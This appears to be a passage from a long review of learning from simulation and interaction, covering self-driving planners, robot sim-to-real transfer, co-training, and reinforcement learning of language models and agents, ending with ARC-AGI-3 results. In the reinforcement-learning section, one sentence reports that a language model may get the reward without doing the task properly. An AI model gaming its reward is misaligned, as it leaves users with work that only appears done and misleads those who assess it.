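A developer can also keep the human recordings and use simulation to fill gaps in them. In *SIMSCALE*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) reconstructed about 100,000 real scenes in three dimensions. They moved the car away from its recorded path, by up to 2 metres sideways or 20 metres along the road, and let the surrounding traffic react. A rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the scene then decided what the car should do next. They rendered camera images for each new situation and trained on the real and simulated scenes together.

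The table shows results on navhard, a test of difficult situations, for planners with different designs.

| Planner | Real scenes only | Real and simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LTF | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 27.5 | 32.6 |
| GTRS-Dense, smaller vision network | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| GTRS-Dense, larger vision network | 41.9 | 48.0 |

On navtest, a broader test with 12,146 real scenes, the gains were 0.8 to 2.9 points. The amount of recorded data stayed the same, so the improvement came from the added simulated data.

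How much the extra scenes helped depended on what they contained. Examples from the rule-based planner helped more than examples that always steered the car back to its recorded path, probably because they showed a wider range of solutions. Reactive traffic also helped. The smaller version of GTRS-Dense scored 44.4 with 120,000 scenes that had reactive traffic and 43.7 with 141,000 scenes that did not. LTF, which can propose only one path, began to get worse once the simulated scenes outnumbered the real ones.

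Some of the larger gains on navhard may come from familiarity with rendered images. That test has 244 real scenes, followed by 4,164 synthetic ones rendered with the same kind of technique as the simulated training data. All four planners improved more on the synthetic part. When *DriveZero* added Tian and colleagues' simulated scenes to its own training, its score rose by 8.3 points on the synthetic part but fell by 1.8 on the real part. Much of the improvement may still be genuine, because the synthetic scenes start with the car out of position, a situation the simulated data were meant to teach planners to handle. The scores alone can't be used to separate the two effects.

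Simulation might also help a developer enter a city where it has a map but no recorded driving. Gigaflow's policy could drive on real maps after training only on synthetic ones. The Tartu policies, however, got stuck in some of CARLA's tight turns, perhaps because their training map had no similar turns. *SHRED* (2026) cites NOMAD, a system for studying this kind of transfer between maps through self-play.

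### Generated worlds

Scenes reconstructed from recordings are limited to streets that someone has driven. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes for closed-loop simulation. Such a tool is meant to let developers create situations too rare or dangerous to record, then see how the car's actions change what happens next.

Waymo's announcement gave no benchmark results, so it does not show how much generated scenes improve driving. The generator also learned from a very large collection of video, so using such a system changes the kind of data a driving system depends on but still requires a lot of it. The generator may combine elements of that video in useful new ways, but it could be least accurate in the rare situations where developers most need it.

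### From the simulator to the road

The simulation-to-reality gap is the drop in performance when a system trained in simulation is used in the real world. Much of it can come from perception. Gigapixel's boxes cannot represent debris, weather or lighting, and the Tartu policies assume perfect knowledge of every nearby vehicle. Real sensors miss objects behind walls and misjudge others. Simulated traffic that follows a formula or a copy of the policy may also react quite differently from people.

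Driving further in the same simulator doesn't reveal how much these omissions matter. Suppose a simulator represents the conditions of 99.9% of real kilometres, and that in those conditions a car has one incident every 3 million kilometres. If it has one every 1,000 kilometres in the remaining 0.1%, its overall rate per kilometre is

$$\frac{0.999}{3{,}000{,}000}+\frac{0.001}{1{,}000}\approx 1.33\times10^{-6},$$

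or one incident every 750,000 kilometres. Making the car ten times safer in the simulated conditions would raise this only to about 970,000 kilometres, because most incidents would occur in conditions that the simulator lacks.

Some developers have begun to test on real roads. Xiaomi's team trained its policy on the company's own driving logs, using self-play, domain randomisation and imperfect perception data. It then installed the policy in a small fleet and released a video of the car driving itself on a crowded city street. *DriveZero* does not report how far the fleet drove, how often a person took over or whether there were any collisions, so the deployment shows that the policy can control a real car in traffic, but not how safely it does so.

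## Experiments that train robots in simulation and on real machines

Robot experiments can test how well skills learned in simulation transfer to real machines more thoroughly than driving experiments can, because a robot arm can attempt the same task dozens of times in a laboratory without endangering anyone. Walking skills now transfer well, but robots that handle objects lose more of their skill. Researchers try to reduce this loss by changing the simulator or adding experience from real machines.

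### Domain randomisation

A simulator never matches the friction, weights and lighting of a real workshop exactly. Domain randomisation, which the Tartu driving policies also needed, deals with this in four steps:

1. Researchers list the properties they can't measure well, such as friction, mass, lighting and the delay between a command and the motor's response. They choose a range for each.
2. At the start of every simulated trial, the program draws a new value for each property from its range.
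3. The policy attempts the task under those values and learns from the result, usually by reinforcement learning.
4. After many trials, the researchers run the policy on the real robot. They call this zero-shot transfer if the policy gets no further training there.

Suppose a robot holds a 300-gram glass between two fingers. If each finger presses with force $F$ and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, the glass stays put as long as

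$$2\mu F\ge mg,$$

where $mg$, the weight of the glass, is about 2.94 newtons. In a simulator with $\mu$ fixed at 0.5, a policy can learn to press with 3 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.4, that grip supports only 2.4 newtons and the glass falls. A policy trained with $\mu$ anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 has to press with 4.9 newtons, which holds the real glass but might crush a paper cup. Wider ranges therefore protect against larger errors in the simulator but make the policy more cautious, unless it can work out the friction as it goes.

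The idea of randomising a simulator dates from at least 1997. That year, according to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Jakobi proposed fully randomising everything in a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the idea to train a network to locate objects on a table. The training images were crude simulations in which every surface had a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern. The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using its estimates and ordinary motion-planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

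This network learned from labelled images and took no actions, so its success can't be due to interaction. Coverage seems to have mattered more than the number of images. With 10,000 images, accuracy fell significantly when Tobin and colleagues used fewer than 1,000 textures. 10,000 images with 1,000 textures gave about the same accuracy as 1,000 images.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI applied domain randomisation to a five-fingered robot hand. Standard software worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy had to turn them without dropping the cube. Automatic domain randomisation, their method, starts with a single simulated environment and widens the range of simulated conditions as the policy improves. The best policy trained for several months. In ten trials on the real hand, it completed at least half of the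 moves for a fully scrambled cube 60% of the time and all of them 20% of the time. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. When the policy had to rely on cameras alone for this measurement, it completed half of the moves in 20% of trials and never finished.

A better-controlled comparison used the easier task of turning a block to a series of target orientations. Two policies with the same network and settings each trained for just under 14 days, one with manually chosen ranges and the other with automatically widened ranges. In simulation, the policy with manually chosen ranges reached 42.5 targets per trial and the other reached 40.5. On the real hand, the policy with manually chosen ranges reached only 2.7, while the other reached 13.3. The simulated scores therefore did not predict which policy would work better on the robot.

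Both policies had the same training time, so the advantage on the real hand probably came from the wider range of conditions, though the gradual increase in difficulty may also have helped. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to train a third policy on the full ranges from the start and test it on the real hand. They made this comparison only in simulation, where policies trained that way learned more slowly.

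The cube policy also had a memory of the trial so far. In simulation, it took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and eventually about 4 seconds. Akkaya and colleagues think the policy was learning the physics of the particular cube while handling it. But training under a wide range of conditions doesn't prepare a policy for every later change. A block-turning policy from OpenAI's earlier work had averaged 18.8 targets on the real hand but reached only 4.0 when the team ran it again, presumably because they had since modified the hardware.

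### Practice without variety

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by practising with feedback, but it can still fail if its practice sessions are all much the same. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues tested this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate their levels at random. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested them on new levels. Every agent practised for 200 million steps, so only the variety of levels differed.

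Agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close this gap. With 100 levels, an agent practised each one for an average of two million steps, compared with 20,000 steps with 10,000 levels.

In another test, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. These networks were small by current standards, and larger ones did better on new levels. The experiment is still clear evidence that interaction needs variety, because it changes the variety of levels while holding interaction fixed.

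### Walking, flying and handling objects

Goldberg attributes the difficulty of handling objects to the physics of touch. The contacts between a gripper and an object are precise and keep changing, the materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic variations in their surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Walking robots also depend on contact and friction, but they can probably tolerate larger errors, because a robot whose foot slips a little can correct its balance at the next step.

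*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes the same difference between walking and handling. It credits reinforcement learning in simulation with the widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots, some of which cross rough ground or do flips without further training. But it gives another reason why hands lag behind: touch sensors and motors are hard to model. Its own method approximates touch from the distances between simulated surfaces. *Closing the Reality Gap* reports that a five-fingered hand trained this way could grasp and manipulate real objects without further training, and argues that people underrate simulation for such tasks.

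*ExoStart* (2025) partly supports Goldberg's account. It trained robot hands in simulation, starting from demonstrations that people recorded with an exoskeleton. The hands succeeded more than half the time on a wide range of real tasks, including turning objects within the hand. They did worse at installing a light bulb. *ExoStart* attributes this partly to inaccurate simulation of the bulb entering the socket.

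*DexSim2Real* (2026) measured how much less successful robots were in reality than in simulation under three kinds of randomisation. Its own method uses a large pre-trained model to adjust the simulator.

| Method | Picking and placing: simulated | Picking and placing: real | Stacking: simulated | Stacking: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomisation | 93.2% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 58.3% |
| Automatic randomisation | 94.1% | 78.2% | 85.3% | 65.1% |
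| DexSim2Real | 96.8% | 92.3% | 93.1% | 85.7% |

Performance dropped more on stacking than on picking and placing under every method, as expected if precise contact is the problem. But the new method reduced the drop on stacking from 30 points to 7, so Goldberg's description of simulation as notoriously unreliable for manipulation now seems too strong for tasks like these. The developers measured these results themselves. They attribute the improvement to better visual realism and additional kinds of sensing, which suggests that contact was only part of the problem. A test with the same sensors and plain randomisation would show how much the adjusted simulator contributed.

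### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Another approach is to train a policy on simulated and real demonstrations together, which roboticists call co-training. If $L_R$ is the loss on the real demonstrations and $L_S$ the loss on the simulated ones, training minimises

$$L=\alpha L_R+(1-\alpha)L_S,$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing each training example from the real set. With 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations, simply pooling them gives $\alpha\approx0.024$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the program draws each real demonstration 40 times as often as each simulated one.

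Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained a robot to push a T-shaped block to a marked position. They combined 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones, tried up to six values of the mixing ratio $\alpha$ for each combination, and tested each policy in 20 trials on the real robot. With 10 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 trials without simulated data and in 14 with the best mixture. With 50, it succeeded in 10 without simulated data and in 19 with the best mixture. With 150 real demonstrations and no simulated data, it succeeded in all 20.

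Both kinds of data were recordings, so none of this gain came from interaction. Starting from 50 real demonstrations, adding 100 more helped about as much as adding up to 2,000 simulated ones. The simulated ones may still be cheaper, because a planning program produced them automatically, while a person had to steer the real robot.

To find out when adding simulated demonstrations stops helping, Wei and colleagues replaced the real robot with a second simulator whose physics and lighting differed from the first. This let them run 200 trials per policy and use up to 4,000 demonstrations from the first simulator. As they added these demonstrations, the success rate rose and then levelled off. Only more demonstrations from the second simulator raised the maximum success rate.

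The researchers attribute this to the range of situations that the demonstrations covered. On the real robot, a co-trained policy mostly chose actions like those in the real demonstrations and used the simulated ones in situations that the real ones lacked. Once the simulated demonstrations had filled those gaps, adding more of them helped little. This explanation is plausible, but a direct test would compare simulated demonstrations that fill the gaps with an equal number that only repeat situations already in the real set.

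The levelling-off was much less visible in open-loop error. On held-out recordings from the second simulator, the error in predicted actions fell by about 18% for each doubling of demonstrations from the first simulator and 33% for each doubling from the second. A team that measured only this error could therefore keep adding simulated data after the robot had stopped improving.

Wei and colleagues also tested which differences between the simulators mattered. Matching the physics exactly improved success by 15.5%, which supports Goldberg's emphasis on contact. Matching the appearance exactly slightly lowered success when the physics still differed. The cause is concept shift. The same push moves the block differently in the two simulators, so the correct action for the same image differs too, and identical-looking images don't give the policy enough information to choose between them. Performance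 recovered when the researchers gave the policy an extra input identifying the simulator.

*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), which used the same pushing task, also concludes that simulated and real demonstrations differ in their fine movements, partly because contact works differently in simulation. It recommends learning those movements only from real data.

Studies on other tasks mostly find that simulated data help, but by different amounts:

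- Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested six tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, with 20 or 50 real demonstrations per task. Simulated data improved performance by an average of 38%, even when the simulated scenes differed noticeably from the real ones. Goldberg is one of the co-authors.
- *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) raised success from 52% to 86% by adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones. The gains were largest in conditions that the real demonstrations did not cover, which is further support for the coverage explanation.
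- *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) started with equal amounts of real and simulated data and then added more simulation, up to five times the real amount. Success rose from 60% to 80% on one task and from 30% to 50% on another for Diffusion Policy, a common imitation method. A different method, ACT, never succeeded at either task with any mixture.
- *Zero-HLM* (2026) added 400 or 800 simulated demonstrations to 100 real ones for a humanoid robot. Average success was 46.7% with 400 and 53.3% with 800, or 28 and 32 successes in 60 trials, a difference that could easily be chance. On one of the three tasks, both mixtures did worse than 800 simulated demonstrations alone.

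The *Zero-HLM* result indicates that real data do not always improve a mixture. The paper suggests that remaining visual differences between the real and simulated images may have limited the benefit. According to *TUCO* (2026), researchers have mostly studied mixing ratios and training strategies, and paid little attention to which simulated demonstrations are worth including. The results on coverage suggest that the choice of demonstrations could matter as much as the ratio.

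### Practice on real hardware

A robot can also practise on the machine it will use, which avoids errors in simulated physics. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, did this at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for two robot arms. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks, and then from demonstrations of the particular task. After that, it improved by practice, in rounds:

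1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake, as in some versions of DAgger.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how much longer the robot will need to finish. It learns to give very poor values to situations that lead to failure.
3. The training program uses these predictions to label each action as good or bad.
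4. The policy trains on all the attempts, including the failures, with the label as an extra input. When the robot next works, it always receives the label "good".

The label depends on an action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the value function had predicted. Suppose it predicts that a robot needs 60 more seconds to fold a shirt. If it predicts another 40 seconds after 10 seconds of work, the robot has gained 10 seconds and the advantage is

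$$-10-40+60=+10.$$

If it instead predicts 65 more seconds, perhaps because the shirt has slipped, the advantage is $-15$. Actions with an advantage above a chosen threshold count as good, as do all the operator's corrections.

Practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both tasks. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself, and human raters judged each attempt. The company also reports running the robot for 13 hours making espresso and for over two hours folding laundry in a new home.

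Most of the gain in throughput must have come from speed, since

$$\text{throughput}=\frac{\text{success rate}}{\text{average time per attempt}}.$$

If the success rate on the espresso task rose from 80% to 90%, failures would halve, but throughput would rise by only an eighth at the same speed. To double throughput, the average attempt would also have to take about 44% less time. More demonstrations would probably not have produced that speedup, because copying a human operator does not train a robot to work faster than the operator.

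The experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts is the best evidence that the robot's own attempts were useful. It used no operator corrections, so the policy received no new expert examples, yet two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput by 50%. When Amin and colleagues gave the same data to two other reinforcement-learning methods, both struggled to improve on the policy from before practice, so the gain also depended on how the policy learned from the attempts.

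However, the main comparison was with the policy before practice, which had learned from less data. A fairer control would use the same number of operator hours to collect new demonstrations, including recoveries from common mistakes. If training on these improved the policy as much, wider coverage would explain the gain. Another control would train a policy on labelled attempts by a different policy. If it did just as well, the benefit would come from feedback on good and bad actions, and the robot would not need to practise for itself.

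Unlike training in a simulator, practice on real robots also requires people to reset the scene, judge the attempts and sometimes intervene. In box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, but throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. The robot also explores little, so it needs demonstrations good enough to give it a reasonable starting policy.

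Finally, some of the practice was very narrow. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time. Every attempt used the same orange shirt, laid flat in the same way. The test is good evidence that practice can remove a specific mistake, but the Procgen results give reason to doubt that the robot would do as well with other shirts.

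## Language models trained on text and then in interactive environments

A language model starts with much broader data than any robot, because its developers can collect a large share of what people have written online. They then train it on worked examples and, increasingly, in environments where it acts and gets feedback. Because these stages happen in sequence, researchers can change one and keep the others fixed, although they mostly do this with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

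### Three stages of training

1. In pre-training, the model reads up to trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. Its loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that token, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The result is a base model.
2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample requests. This is behaviour cloning applied to text. If a stronger model wrote the answers, researchers call it distillation.
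3. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds.

In a code repository, for example, the model reads a bug report, edits some files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It gets the reward if the tests pass. In a browser, it clicks and types, and a program checks whether the right order reached the shop's database. In a game, the reward can be the score. Like the Tartu driving policies, a language model may find ways to get the reward without doing the task properly.

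A common method called GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, then compares the answers. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore relies on the earlier stages to produce a model that succeeds at least occasionally.

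### Why text is the best case for volume

Halevy and colleagues argued that large datasets work when people already leave behind huge records of the task, and language models fit that description better than anything else in machine learning. If someone asks for a program that sorts recipes by cooking time, perhaps nobody has made that exact request before, but the training text contains thousands of sorting programs and recipes. Because the text covers so much, many tasks that are new to the user are combinations of things already in it.

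Text also offers a way around concept shift. A user can tell a language model whether a speed limit is in kilometres or miles. The changed rule then becomes part of the input, and the model can handle it if it has learned to use such statements.

The choice of text still matters. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried to predict which text prepares a model for tasks that nobody planned for. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model with limited computing power can extract from data. They estimate it as

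$$S\approx\sum_i\big(\ell_i(x_i)-\ell_{\text{final}}(x_i)\big),$$

where $\ell_i(x_i)$ is the loss on token $x_i$ when the model first met it and $\ell_{\text{final}}(x_i)$ is the finished model's loss on the same token. Suppose that the loss at four points in training is 4, 1, 1, 1 on an endlessly repeated sentence, 4, 4, 4, 4 on random letters and 4, 3, 2, 1 on a textbook. If the finished model's loss on each text equals the last value, the sums are 3, 0 and 6. The textbook has the highest epiplexity because the model keeps learning from it.

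Su and colleagues trained a separate small model on each of the five largest sources in the Pile, a public text collection. Sources with higher epiplexity gave higher average accuracy on seven sets of test questions, with a correlation of 0.88. This result is suggestive, but it rests on only five sources ($p=0.05$). They then used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose the training text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. That model averaged 43.3% on a wider set of tests, compared with 42.8% for an earlier selection method and 42.2% with no selection.

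Another of their results is more relevant to breadth. A model trained only on the Pile's web-crawl text did better than one trained on text that the earlier selection method chose from all 17 sources. A web crawl probably covers more subjects and styles than research papers or computer code, so this result supports the argument for large, loosely filtered collections. But the web crawl may instead have helped because it resembled the test questions more closely than the other sources did.

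### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning under changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether a model follows the rule in its prompt when that rule differs from the one in training. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta that accepts text and images, on two tasks:

- In GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13.
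- In V-IRL, the model follows written directions through city streets. During training, it answered with compass directions such as "northeast". In the test, it had to use relative ones such as "slightly left".

They also changed the appearance but not the rules, by training on black cards and testing on red ones, or training on routes in New York and testing in other cities. For each task, further fine-tuning and RL started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation. The first two rows below show the share of card games solved, and the next two show the share of correct navigation steps.

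| Change in the test | Before | After more fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Relative directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Relative directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards, images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities, images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved the score in every row and further fine-tuning lowered it, but the sizes of the effects vary a lot. After RL, the model still failed about 85% of card games with the new values. The large gain in other cities may be based on few routes, since all three percentages are consistent with a test of only 18.

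The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% plausibly happened because every training prompt stated the same rule, so a model could ignore the statement and still get every training example right. Such a model would keep answering "northeast" when the prompt asks for "left" or "right". More examples with the same rule would not fix this, but examples with several different rules might. Chu and colleagues did not test that, although they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on varied instructions improved performance on unseen tasks. Their result is therefore strong evidence against fine-tuning on narrow data, but weaker evidence against fine-tuning in general.

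The RL model also received feedback that ordinary fine-tuning does not provide. A program checked whether each answer was right, and the model could then revise it. RL raised the score under the new card values by only 0.48 percentage points with one check per problem, but by 5.99 points with ten checks and the same total computation.

RL also needed a suitable starting point. Every run on the card game failed without prior fine-tuning, because the base model rambled and the checker could not find an answer to reward. RL also could not fix a model that had been fine-tuned too much.

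Later work also suggests that fine-tuning data affects how well models generalize. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes RL's advantage to the data each method learns from, and proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the gap. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that fine-tuning before RL helped stop agents (models that take a series of actions) from forgetting earlier skills, but made them worse in domains the fine-tuning data left out.

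### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things its base model could already do. Their evidence is a measure called pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its expected pass@$k$ on that problem is

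$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 11% to 40%. But with 256 attempts on each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, for a pass@256 of 99.7%, while the trained model solves only A and scores 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems. They tested it on held-out problems from the same source and on MATH500, a separate collection.

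| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The gains in pass@1 are large, but pass@256 falls by about five points on the held-out problems. It hardly changes on MATH500, so this decline is less general than the paper's summary suggests. Later training also mostly improved the model's accuracy on the problems it practised. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16.4 points on those problems and by 3.2 points on the held-out ones. This resembles the result for Procgen agents trained on too few levels.

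Other checks support the main claim. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 with many attempts. After RL, it solved 19, all of them among the 23. The researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them, so the base models' success does not seem to come from lucky guesses.

By contrast, a model trained through distillation on the long written solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every value of $k$. In this comparison, the range of problems a model could solve grew with new recorded data but not with practice.

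But pass@1 often matters most to users. A correct answer among 256 samples is useful only if there is a way to identify it, such as a test suite for code. Even if RL adds no new abilities, it matters for real-world performance because it makes the abilities from pre-training reliable enough to use.

#### The replies

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that RL can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if training follows a curriculum. This makes sense given how GRPO works. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Practice on easier versions could raise the success rate until the model can learn from the hard version.

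Two other studies suggest that the limit depends partly on what the model practises:

- Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, started with a small model that had almost stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RL. Continuing the same training raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 points. Training in 400 new environments raised it by 3.37 points with less than a third of the computation.
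- *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 25,000 real programming problems with 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four kinds of exercise. The synthetic set gave a higher pass@10 on programming and better results on mathematics, which neither set was meant to teach.

Neither result refutes Yue and colleagues, because neither comes from comparing the trained model with its base model over hundreds of attempts. But both show that a plateau on one set of problems does not mean that RL in general has plateaued.

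Yue and colleagues suggest that RL could produce new abilities if the model interacted with an environment over many turns, instead of submitting one answer to a checker. They cite David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is the best-known statement of this position. The essay forecasts that agents will learn mainly from their own experience, and argues that in fields such as mathematics and programming, models have nearly exhausted what human data can teach them. Results so far partly support this forecast, since practice can improve on imitation, but current RL still depends heavily on human text to get started.

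### More environments, and more kinds of environment

Testing that forecast requires environments, and researchers now build them by the hundred. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that "environment scaling" can mean recording more attempts at a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, or building worlds with different rules. The first two don't expose a model to new rules.

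Each of Zeng and colleagues' environments is a program that generates problems and checks answers. One produces lists of numbers for the model to sort by hand, and makes the lists longer once the model gets at least 90% right. The researchers set aside 50 of their 400 environments for testing and trained models on up to 256 of the others. Training on more environments consistently improved performance on the test environments. In a separate comparison, training on all 400 environments beat training on a collection of 103,000 mathematics problems by about two points on the six benchmarks. Building the environments took expert engineering, but the mathematics collection had cost about $138,000.

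*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, increased the number of training environments from zero to 1,978. Each environment combines a database with tools for reading or changing it. The average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, and most of the gain came before 500 environments. However, the score at zero environments matches that of the original open model, and the full training also included 40,000 recorded attempts by another ByteDance model, so part of the rise may come from imitating that model.

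Training in more environments does not always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models that accept images, using either a pool of 200 environments or a subset of 30, with the same computing budget each time. The table gives the models' scores on single-turn and multi-turn tasks in environments they had never seen.

| Training environments | 4B model, one turn | 4B model, several turns | 8B model, one turn | 8B model, several turns |
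|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Whole pool | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30, sampled evenly by category | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
| 30, chosen for varied abilities | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

The successful subset covered all 72 abilities that the researchers had identified, with little repetition. The researchers also avoided pairs of environments that pushed the model's parameters in opposite directions. When they skipped that check, the smaller model's score on tasks with several turns fell from 12.2 to 6.8. Coverage and compatibility therefore mattered more than the number of environments. With a fixed amount of computation, a model gets less practice in each environment of a larger pool, so training on the whole pool might work better with more computation.

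The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) similarly concludes that adding environments helps, but that the gains level off quickly if the environments are too alike.

The realism of a training environment seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, agents trained on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, did better in a simulated science laboratory than agents trained in a more realistic household environment. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in a fictional world and tested them in new worlds that shared no facts with it. The agents searched and answered about as well in the new worlds as in the original, so they had learned how to search instead of memorising facts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that agents trained with a simulated search engine scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live one. The advantage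 depended on giving the simulator a detailed description of the starting situation.

Most of these scores come from automatic checks, which is a serious limitation because a higher score alone doesn't show that users would accept more of the work. A project's maintainers may refuse a code change that passes every test because it is hard to read or breaks something the tests don't cover. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to submit the same changes to both the tests and the maintainers.

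### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of novelty

It is hard to find a task that is new to a model trained on most of the web and in thousands of environments. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to provide new tasks through turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

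According to the foundation's paper on the benchmark, the best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The Standard harness lets any model keep notes of its own choosing from one turn to the next. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

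| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each row compares the same trained model at the same setting, so the difference between the columns comes from the harness. This is clear evidence that an engineered component can matter a great deal even for a model with enormous training data. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, is misleading because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

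The harness is only part of the explanation. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that giving Sol the same two features tripled its low score. The result was still far from 99.9%, so Astra itself must be much better at these games.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. On the Standard harness, it recorded rules and planned moves in its notes, using a compact shorthand. Its parameters stay fixed during a game, so it learns the rules by interacting with the game and remembering what happened. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, noting that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

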